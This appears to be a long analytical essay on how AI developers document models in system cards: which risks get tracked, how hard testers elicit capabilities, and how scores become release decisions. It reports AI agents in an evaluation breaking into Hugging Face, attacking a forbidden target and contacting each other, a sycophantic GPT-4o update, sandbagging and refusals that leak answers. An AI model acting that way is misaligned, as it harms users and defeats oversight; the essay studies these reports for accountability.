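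Each category has two threshold levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

To build tests, the team works out how an attacker might cause the harm and looks for tasks that stand in for the difficult steps. The headings in the GPT-6.2 card follow this logic closely. Its biology section has separate headings for tests of the High level, tests of the Critical level, and "additional informational assessments".

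OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra, but not Sol, also reached High in self-improvement, a first for a model the company had released to the public.

Because GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, the framework required safeguards even for internal use at OpenAI. The company encrypted the stored model, restricted access and monitored every session in which the model used tools. It also added alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it, and paused any work that didn't comply. The card has a separate section on internal use largely because a tracked category had reached a threshold.

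A test can belong to a tracked category and still have no effect on the formal finding. Turner describes one in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms. The model had to operate the instruments and recover from experimental mistakes, with no help once a run had started. OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a worrying result. Recording the test is much better than nothing, but without a threshold, no score on it could have triggered a formal finding.

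Risks outside the tracked categories get less coverage. OpenAI puts some of them on a second list of "research categories", which it studies without full thresholds. In the GPT-5.6 card, two of these, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming in a test), share about three pages, mostly on work by outside evaluators, compared with 33 pages for the three tracked categories.

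Other risks get a test and a score but no stated consequence. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708 on avoiding gory content, down from 0.800 for GPT-5.5, and the two cheaper models in the family scored about 0.6. OpenAI also ran the new model on past ChatGPT conversations and forecast a 40% rise in sexual content that breaks its rules, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. It judged that the rate was still low and that the model met its "safety bar", but gave no figure for the bar next to the result. The judgement may well be right, but the card gives no preset level at which OpenAI would have had to hold the model back.

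A company that worries about a risk will write about it in detail even if the risk is outside the formal list. Anthropic, for example, gives cybersecurity a 14-page chapter of its own, after the chapter on its Responsible Scaling Policy. The list matters most for risks that the company would rather not discuss at length or hasn't yet thought about.

### Persuasion and manipulation

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed about whether persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe, belonged on the list of risks. OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked it, and in August 2024 GPT-4o reached the "medium" level for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories. OpenAI removed persuasion when it rewrote the framework in April 2025. It said it would instead address persuasion through rules for the model's behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning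 and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, at a scale that causes severe harm. That November, Google DeepMind included a section on harmful manipulation in its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

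OpenAI's reasoning has some merit. Persuasion tends to do harm gradually and through many people's choices, so it fits poorly on a list meant for sudden or irreversible catastrophes. It is also hard to measure, because a test subject who changes an answer on a questionnaire may not change a vote. But rules and investigations deal with misuse that someone has noticed, and neither measures persuasion before release. GPT-6.2 had the same three tracked categories, and no heading in the GPT-5.6 card mentions persuasion.

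Anthropic's September card illustrates what a developer has to report when a risk is listed. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the score fell in the range for its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score close to the maximum on the test and because the targets were simulated people. The threshold probably comes from the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with European and Californian rules, since the test isn't in the Responsible Scaling Policy chapter. The test seems to be a poor one, but readers still learn that the model reached the danger range on the only measure available and that Anthropic doesn't trust the measure. OpenAI's cards don't give readers even that much information about its models on this risk.

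### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, ten days after dropping persuasion from its list, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users noticed that the updated model praised bad ideas, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained how the update came to be released.

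Before a release of this kind, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of tasks, had experienced staff try the model by hand, tested for serious harms, and gave the new version to a small share of users for comparison. The automated scores looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't yet made that research part of the process. It released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was the wrong decision.

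The template only partly explains this omission. People inside the company had the relevant information and no field to record it in, but the update had no system card, so the missing field was in OpenAI's internal checks rather than in a public document. The decision-makers also heard the testers' concern and overruled it. A row marked "sycophancy" wouldn't have guaranteed a different decision, but it would have given the testers a number to set against the other numbers, which would have been easier to defend in a launch meeting than "slightly off".

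OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch. The GPT-5 card, published that August, had a subsection on sycophancy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, added baseline tests for emotional reliance and mental health. By then OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that, by its count, cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. In August 2026, with an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI published dedicated tests for users under 18 for the first time, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. By October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) had added a section on a test called MentalHealthBench.

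The GPT-5.6 card no longer has a heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it under another name, but readers have no obvious place to check whether the problem of 2025 has come back.

The same sequence occurred again in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and agents that had been given separate tasks contacted one another in the process. The GPT-6 Astra card, published two months later, included new tests for both kinds of behaviour. In one test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and added a second, forbidden target in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts. In a sample of the models' reasoning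 on these problems, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had speculated about other agents and how to contact them in 43% of cases, compared with under 4% for Astra.

In that section, OpenAI wrote that none of its measurements captured the tendency of agents working for the same user to communicate with each other, "a behavior we noticed in internal testing". Nobody published a comparable statement about GPT-4o. The sentence shows that authors can record behavior they have noticed but not tested when they choose to. In this case, the card already had a section on agents communicating with each other, which was created only after a break-in.

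### Which releases get a document

Changes to a card's sections make no difference for a model that has no card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model wouldn't get a separate card because it wasn't a frontier model. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. The first version was a few pages long, and critics complained that it didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

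Both companies could cite a rule for when to publish a card. OpenAI's required one for a new frontier model, and Google regarded the March version as experimental. But the developer decides what counts as frontier or experimental, and people use the model either way. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best argument against relying on capability to decide when a card is required, because it made the model worse for its users without making it more capable.

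The question of which model versions a card should cover was still open in 2026. OpenAI's March card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro, the more expensive version that uses more computation on each answer. Dangerous-capability tests are supposed to measure the most a model can do, so it seems wrong to leave out the strongest version.

OpenAI has since become much more thorough about documenting small releases. Its *Deployment safety* page lists documents for an image generator, a voice model, a model for cybersecurity work and a program that detects images of child sexual abuse. Many are addenda to earlier cards. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a separate model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and repeats most of the main card's headings on safety, health and alignment. OpenAI also added an appendix on Dots, which are always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, to that model's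 card nearly four weeks after the card first came out. An addendum is a reasonable way to avoid repetition, but it also keeps the earlier card's choice of topics. Those topics were chosen for a model that answers questions, and an agent that runs all day may have risks that nobody considered then.

A card normally accompanies a release, so a model that a company keeps for its own staff usually has no card.

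### How outsiders grade the frameworks

The list of tracked categories comes from a company's safety framework, so the quality of that framework matters. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

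In nearly all the frameworks, companies didn't quantify how much risk they would accept or specify what capability would make them pause development. They also had no systematic way to look for risks they hadn't already identified, which is the most important gap here. In other safety-critical industries, companies have to search for hazards before listing them. AI developers mostly started with a list, and made the additions described above after something had gone wrong.

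The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes the broader AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas, including safety frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

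Both assessments come from organisations that want stricter rules, and both rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company with good practices but a vague published framework would score badly. The criteria also assume that methods from aviation or nuclear power carry over to AI. Some may not, because it is much easier to estimate the probability that a valve will fail than the probability that someone will use a chatbot to build a weapon. The lack of a search for unknown risks is harder to excuse, because such a search requires no numerical estimates.

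### The case for a short list

Developers have good reasons not to track every risk. Testing seriously for a grave risk can take a lot of computing or scarce expertise. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for "universal jailbreaks" in GPT-5.6, prompts that defeat its safeguards across many requests. Turner reports that OpenAI also brought in two leading experts on pandemics to see whether they could get new ideas for biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. No company could test 40 risks this thoroughly, and if a framework required it to, the likely result would be 40 shallow tests.

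Readers' attention is limited too. Even Mowshowitz, who reads these cards more closely than almost anyone, tried to skip the parts of the GPT-6.2 card that looked just as expected. He wrote that many such things need to be in it "in case something goes wrong".

A short list also lets people compare releases. The individual tests change often. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its "harassment" category into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". In the next card it dropped two tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) because recent models scored too close to the maximum. OpenAI warns readers against comparing most scores with those in older cards. But the tracked categories have stayed the same since April 2025, so readers can see that OpenAI's flagship was High in cybersecurity in July 2026 and Critical in September, and that its first public model to reach High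 in self-improvement came out in November. This works only within one company, because Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels for chemical and biological weapons don't correspond to OpenAI's High and Critical in any way that a reader could check.

The argument for depth seems right about which risks should have thresholds that can stop a release, but it is a much weaker reason for not mentioning the others. It takes almost no effort to add a sentence about what testers noticed, or a paragraph on which risks the company considered and why it left them off the list. OpenAI explained why it dropped persuasion once, in the framework, so someone who reads only the cards would not know that persuasion had been on the list.

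## How hard the testers tried: elicitation effort

A developer that tracks a risk has to test for it, but the test may miss much of what the model can do. A model can fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, or because the tester gave it one try, no tools and a vague instruction. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A score always depends on both the model and the test set-up, so one model can get quite different scores on the same questions.

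The smile detector of 2018 needed no elicitation, so a reader who knew the dataset and the decision threshold knew almost everything about the test. A language model's score depends on much more, including how hard the testers tried to elicit its abilities.

| What a reader needs to know | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | An early version may be weaker than the one on sale |
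| Active safeguards | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Prompts | Clearer instructions, or a request to reason step by step, can raise the score |
| Tools and scaffolding (software that lets the model plan, run code and check its work) | A model without a web search or a command line may fail tasks it could otherwise do |
| Number of attempts, and how the tester combined them | The best of ten answers is usually better than the average one |
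| Token and time budget | The model may run out before it finishes |
| Further training | Training can remove refusals or add practice on similar tasks |
| Staff effort | Someone who spends weeks on a test will find faults that someone with an afternoon misses |

The 2018 template has a field for the version but none for attempts, budgets or staff effort. Elicitation is also missing from the main headings of the 2025 and 2026 cards compared above.

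Details about elicitation effort matter most when a score is low. If a model passes a test of a dangerous ability even under poor conditions, it probably has that ability, barring lucky guesses or leaked questions. A failure is reassuring only if the tester tried about as hard as a capable attacker would. Companies mostly use these tests to argue that a model is not too dangerous to release, so sceptical readers often most want to know how much effort went into getting a low score.

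### One try or ten

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task each time it tries, and one try doesn't affect the next. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 65%. In general, a model with a chance *p* per try succeeds at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Testers call this probability pass@k, so the same model scores 10% at pass@1 and about 65% at pass@10.

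Stein-Perlman (2025) recalls in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Anthropic once planned to give its models ten tries at a task and count it as passed if the model succeeded at least once. The reason was that if a model succeeds 10% of the time, someone could probably improve it without much difficulty. By 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models one attempt at AI research tasks.

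Readers can't convert one kind of score into the other by themselves, because an average of 10% over a whole benchmark doesn't mean a 10% chance on every task. Here are three imaginary models with the same score at one try:

| Chance of success per try | Score with one try | Score with ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 65% |
| 20% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 45% |
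| 100% on a tenth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% |

To tell these models apart, a reader needs the results task by task, or at least both scores.

Ten tries also help more in some fields than in others. A hacker knows at once which attempt got into the system and can ignore the other nine. Someone in a laboratory may need weeks to find out that a protocol was wrong, so ten protocols of which only one is good are much less useful. So pass@10 seems a fair measure for hacking and many programming tasks, but it probably overstates how much a model would help with biology.

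### Three scores that rose on a second look

Stein-Perlman gives three examples of poor elicitation, all involving now-obsolete models, and describes them as cherry-picked. They therefore indicate how large the effect can be, but not how common it is.

RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The 0.30 gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's results. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain the difference. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, perhaps for an acceptable reason. Someone who saw only Anthropic's figures would have concluded that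 both models were much weaker at this work than METR had found the older one to be.

Meta relied on tests of hacking skill to rule out dangerous abilities in a model. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests gave Meta no good reason to think so.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on single attempts. It later recalculated the score for the same model with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. If the model's chance of success had been 0.15 on every task, it would have needed eight attempts at each task to reach that score, since 1 − 0.85⁸ is about 0.73.

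Anthropic's and Meta's scores were low because of how they ran the tests, while Google DeepMind's was low because of how it counted the answers. Reporting the number of attempts would have let readers see the problem with Google DeepMind's score. It would have helped much less with Meta's, because readers would have needed to know what better prompts and tools could achieve, which nobody knew until someone tried them.

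Ordinary set-up mistakes also get into finished cards. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is the most detailed attempt to set out what a developer should report about a test. Its authors work at METR, Stanford, GovAI (a research institute) and SecureBio (which tests AI models for biological risks). They took advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers question-and-answer and task benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, though the authors think it would be easy to extend to hacking and AI self-improvement.

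STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what threat the test is relevant to (3 criteria)
- how the test was built, graded and scored (9)
- elicitation (3)
- the model's results (3)
- the results of people or other comparisons (5)
- how the developer interpreted the results (5)

A report gets half a point for meeting the stated minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. The information has to be in the report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives human experts' scores but the report leaves them out, the report gets no credit for them.

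The elicitation group starts with the model version. The developer has to state whether it tested the version it released and whether the safeguards were on. If it tested only an earlier version, it has to estimate how much the two differ in ability, but a one-sentence description is enough.

The developer has to list the safeguards that were active in each test and say whether testers tried to get round them. For full credit, it also has to indicate how hard they tried, such as how long they spent, and how much refusals affected the score. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both with and without safeguards. The version with safeguards can score higher, as it did in two biological tests of OpenAI's o1, perhaps because the training that removed the refusals had also damaged the model.

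The third criterion covers the methods. At minimum, the developer has to list how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and what tools and scaffolding it had. For full credit, the developer also has to give the limits on time or tokens, the sampling settings, how it designed the prompts (with examples if possible), and the data used for any further training. Saying only that the team did "custom fine-tuning" isn't enough.

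In a sample answer, an invented company reports that six researchers worked on elicitation for eight weeks. But the criterion doesn't require developers to report staff time, except on attempts to get round safeguards. A developer could therefore earn full credit without saying whether it spent an afternoon or two months trying to get the best out of the model. This gap is built into a standard that was written to prevent such omissions. A team that doesn't log its hours at the time can't recover them later.

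The standard grades only the reporting, so a thorough description of a hopeless test would score full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Grading only the reporting seems the right choice, because readers can recognise a hopeless test from a full description but not from a bare score.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, so the companies couldn't have written them to meet it. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies published too little about their tests to compare.

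For most of the tests, two of the authors separately checked every applicable criterion and recorded their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, nearly always by consensus, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. Only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors had helped write the standard and believe in it, so their assessment was careful but not independent.

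They counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and for automatic graders. For 16 of them, at least one report met the minimum or better, and for eight, at least one report met the criterion fully. Those totals use the best entry for each criterion from any report, and no single test came close to them. OpenAI's best-described test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19.

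Elicitation methods were among the seven criteria that no report met for any test. Reed and colleagues found some basic information about elicitation in many places, but never enough for a reader to judge whether a score was close to the model's limit.

When one company reported something that another left out, such as confidence intervals or human scores on the same test, the information can't have been very hard or dangerous to publish. Reed and colleagues call these gaps low-hanging fruit, and a better form would probably close many of them. When all three companies left something out, either nobody had thought of including it or they shared a reason not to, and we can't tell which from the comparison.

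### One virology test in two formats

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test shows how much a small choice about test format can hide. The test covers problems in laboratory work, such as why an experiment with a virus has failed. OpenAI's report on o3 used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader would reasonably conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

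SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select every true statement and no false ones. In SecureBio's tests with this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Guessing is much less likely to work in the harder format. A model that picks one of four answers at random is right a quarter of the time. If it must instead identify every true statement among four, it has 15 possible sets to choose from (2⁴ − 1), and with ten statements it has 1,023. In the easy format, a model can also succeed by recognising one obviously correct answer, without knowing whether the others are true.

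Reed and colleagues suggest that the tie arose because the easier test had reached its ceiling. That may be right, although 59% is a low ceiling. The two comparisons also differed because OpenAI used an early set of questions and each organisation ran its own tests. OpenAI wasn't hiding anything, since it named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But readers couldn't tell from the format's name that it could conceal a nine-point difference.

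The format also affects comparisons with people. The experts averaged about 22% on the harder version. Comparing a model's 59% with that figure would make the model look nearly three times as good as a virologist, even though the two scores come from different tests. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, they had to note that the experts had taken the harder version and Gemini the easier one.

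### An OpenAI card from August 2026

OpenAI has since fixed this problem. In its card for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, it used SecureBio's preferred format and compared the models with experts who had taken the test in the same format. The 78th percentile score among 36 virologists was 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% and used it as its threshold, which both new models exceeded.

The rest of the card is uneven when held against the list at the start of this section:

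| Item | What OpenAI reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Near-final versions for the hacking tests, with no further training aimed at hacking before release |
| Active safeguards | Not listed for the biology tests, though the model still refused some questions |
| Prompts | A general description for one hacking benchmark |
| Tools and scaffolding | Described for some tests, such as a Linux machine with common hacking tools |
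| Attempts | 3 for one hacking benchmark and 16 for simulated network attacks; no number in the descriptions of the biology tests |
| Token and time budget | Maximum reasoning effort, but no limits in tokens or hours |
| Further training | None described |
| Staff effort | None described |

By STREAM's criteria, the statement about versions is good, at least for hacking. The information on methods might meet the minimum for one or two of the hacking tests but falls short for most of the biology tests.

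Reporting the reasoning effort setting is an improvement. OpenAI says it tested for dangerous abilities at the maximum setting to find the upper limit, and for everyday safety at the lowest because most people use that setting. If both sets of results had been labeled only "GPT-5.6 Sol", readers could not have known that the model used much more reasoning effort in the first.

OpenAI also explained how it handled refusals on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, reporting both the ordinary score and one that counts every refusal as correct. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 50 right and refuses 20, its ordinary score is 50%. Leaving out the refused questions, as SecureBio does, raises the score to 62.5% (50 out of 80), and counting them as correct raises it to 70%. OpenAI's method gives the most cautious figure, and with this adjustment both models passed the 80% threshold.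 If the card had given only one score and no method, readers could have concluded either that the models passed or that they did not.

The attempt counts in the card are more informative for some tests than for others. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, OpenAI averaged over three single attempts to measure how consistently the model succeeds, since an attacker who needs many tries is easier to detect. For the simulated network attacks, it counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. Both choices are sensible, but OpenAI reported the network results only as "pass" or "fail", so readers can't distinguish a model that succeeded once from one that succeeded every time.

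A model that succeeds 17% of the time would still fail all 16 trials about one time in 20. GPT-5.3 Codex passed one scenario in which the model must steal credentials and change a network's firewall rules. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed it, GPT-5.5 Thinking passed it and GPT-5.6 Sol failed it. OpenAI's models seem unlikely to have repeatedly gained and lost the skill. Chance is a better explanation, and refusals may have played a part. Readers could have checked this if OpenAI had published the number of successes, which it must know.

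OpenAI wrote one sentence about prompting and scaffolding in general, saying that it had tried "a variety of elicitation methods". It added that its tests "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". This warning is true, but it would be true however good or bad the tests were, so readers can't learn from it how far the scores might fall below the model's actual capabilities. The same words appeared in the o3 report of April 2025, and their survival for 16 months fits the idea that people write a new card by starting from the last one.

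OpenAI does publish effort figures elsewhere. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks. That figure is about the strength of the safeguards, and a large number makes the product look safer. A comparable figure for how hard the company tried to bring out dangerous abilities would be more useful to a sceptical reader.

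### What outside testers report

Outside testers have published more of the missing details. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported that it had access from April 2 to 9 and that OpenAI had switched off the biological content filter. It ran each question set at least ten times at a very high reasoning setting and reported how often the model refused. For tasks that the model had to carry out by itself, it named the agent software and the tools, including a program that searches gene sequences and a simulator for a laboratory robot. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand.

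That level of detail lets a reader see where the results are weak. SecureBio didn't systematically try to jailbreak the model. In one set of protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. The model also sometimes declined a task and then suggested an "alternative" that contained much of the answer, so a tester who only counted refusals would have underestimated how much help it gave.

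By the autumn OpenAI was supplying a version without those obstacles. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of the same underlying model, including an unreleased "railfree" one with no biological safeguards. After SecureBio excluded refused questions, the variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test, so the safeguards made little difference to those scores.

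Results differed enormously between variants on a task that asks an agent to get dangerous DNA past the checks that manufacturers run on orders. The railfree variant never refused and scored 69.8%, while the variants with the full set of production safeguards always refused. The first variant that OpenAI supplied with only the external filters switched off refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models tested in this way had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI sent a new variant that refused every time. Because the name "GPT-6.2 Astra" covers both variants that refuse everything on this test and one that refuses nothing, a score is close to meaningless unless the tester says which variant produced it.

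These reports are limited evidence of full elicitation. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later, which left little time to develop new prompts and scaffolding. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, although SecureBio kept control of its methods. Such help is probably necessary because developers know their own models best, but it also means that outside testers may miss the same things the developer missed.

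### The same gap in academic papers

Secrecy can't fully explain these omissions, because academics leave out the same details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. Among the papers on reasoning models with full text available, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off. Among all papers with full text available, only 18.4% gave the date of the test, which matters because a company can change a model without changing its name.

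Readers are then liable to mistake a result about one old or cheap model for a result about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis cannot know that the researchers used a small model with reasoning off and no web search.

They also measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined score on which GPT-5 is set at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But they had to estimate the test date for most papers. Among the 746 that stated a date and used a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than the rest, so the true gap is uncertain, but the tested models were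 behind on both estimates.

Small losses in several parts of the test set-up can compound into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine factors, such as the model, the prompt and the tools. If each preserves 90% of what the model could do and the factors are independent, the test captures 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the model's ability. At 95% each, it captures 63%. In practice the factors are not independent, since a stronger model may need less help from its prompt, so these percentages illustrate the risk and are not estimates of what a real test captures.

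A university researcher who used a public chatbot has no trade secret to protect and little reason to hide whether the reasoning was on. Researchers probably leave this out because nobody asks them to report it. Medical journals have reporting checklists for clinical trials and diagnostic studies that involve AI, but Gringras and Salahshoor say none of them covers the most common kind of study, in which researchers try a named model on a task, and they propose a 13-item checklist to fill the gap. Their evidence doesn't prove that a checklist would work, but it shows that the omission isn't limited to companies, which makes the missing field a more plausible cause.

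### Reasons to keep the details private

Companies have reasons for secrecy that academics lack. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may worry about helping attackers or giving away something of commercial value. Both worries are fair for some items on the list. Attackers could directly use a set of prompts that reliably defeats a safeguard, and scaffolding that makes a model much better at research may have taken months to build.

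Security and competition are much less convincing reasons to withhold the other details of elicitation effort. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a tester made 16 attempts, stopped the model after two hours or spent six weeks on the prompts, and a competitor learns little more. These details would also do the most to help a reader interpret a low score, and a company could publish them at very little risk.

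If details are too sensitive to publish, a developer can still meet the STREAM criterion by giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and printing that body's statement about them in the report. STREAM also allows developers to redact test questions, so that a reader can see how hard a question is without learning which pathogen it concerns.

The arrangement is better than no disclosure, but its value depends on what the outsider sees. Someone who reads only a summary prepared by the company can confirm little about the elicitation. To attest that it was good, the outsider needs the transcripts, the failed attempts and enough time to try other methods. "Followed best practice" is also a weak assurance because, as Meta's result showed, another team can raise a score from 5% to 100%.

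The best check is for an outsider to try to beat the developer's score and publish the result. If a capable team with good access can't get a higher score, readers have a reason to trust the original, even without seeing the prompts. If it can, the size of the difference is more informative than any description of the method. SecureBio's reports are closer to this kind of check than to an attestation, because SecureBio ran its own tests rather than examining OpenAI's.

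Another objection is that the cards are already long, and few people will welcome more tables of settings. An independent body can't help with that, but McCaslin and colleagues' template lets developers describe their standard set-up once and then note only the exceptions. The template is three pages long, and they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. A table with one row per test would add little to a long card.

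A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that under-elicitation matters less because current tests don't require long memory or learning on the job, so high scores overstate how useful a model would be to a real attacker. The argument has some merit, but the two errors have different causes, and nobody has measured either well enough to say that they cancel out. Testers can also give the model more help than any plausible attacker could arrange. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports detailed enough for readers to compare the tester's effort with the skills of the attacker the company has in mind, who might be a lone novice or a well-funded group.

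## How test results become a safety judgment, and who makes it

To judge whether a model is safe to release, someone has to infer from its test scores how dangerous it is, and someone has to decide what to do about the danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the *results* included scores on tests about biological weapons. The *inference* was that Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. The *decision* was to release it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections.

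A result can come with a dataset, a model version, a number of attempts, a confidence interval and a human score for comparison. The other two steps have far fewer fields. Only five of STREAM's 28 criteria cover how the developer interpreted the results, and none of the main headings in the cards compared earlier is for disagreements or for who decided. To check the inference and the decision, a reader would need to know:

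- what score would have ruled the danger in, and what score would have ruled it out
- what new evidence would change the developer's mind
- how long the reviewers had
- who disagreed, and why
- who made the decision

A model card could describe every test perfectly and still omit how the results led to a safety judgment and who made it. For example, OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but outsiders learned of them only because the company published an account after withdrawing the update.

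### Conclusions without stated reasons

Stein-Perlman's June 2025 post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, is mainly about this missing step, and secondarily about weak elicitation. Stein-Perlman argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results that often looked strong, but usually didn't explain why those results meant the models were safe.

OpenAI's biological tests of o3 are an example. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have crossed its High threshold. It reported four tests of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, which is when scores are too near the maximum to tell models apart. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or clearly beat human experts. These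 results don't rule out danger, and OpenAI didn't say how it had concluded that o3 was still below the threshold.

OpenAI argued that its models weren't dangerous in cybersecurity, partly because they couldn't "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its Deep Research model scored 70% on them without internet access. Readers couldn't tell whether the threshold for "sufficiently" was 75% or 99%.

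A reason stated in one card could also be missing from the next. In the Claude Sonnet 3.7 card, Anthropic wrote that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that its models were below the threshold on the test and didn't mention the earlier warning.

The companies may have been right. OpenAI's experts, for example, may have had good reasons to think that o3 wouldn't help a novice much. But a score supports a conclusion only if a different score would have counted against it, and the companies mostly didn't say which scores would have.

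When a commenter asked why any of this mattered, Stein-Perlman doubted that test results much affected what companies did. But the month before, Anthropic had released Opus 4 with added protections because it couldn't interpret some test results with confidence.

### What a high biology score means

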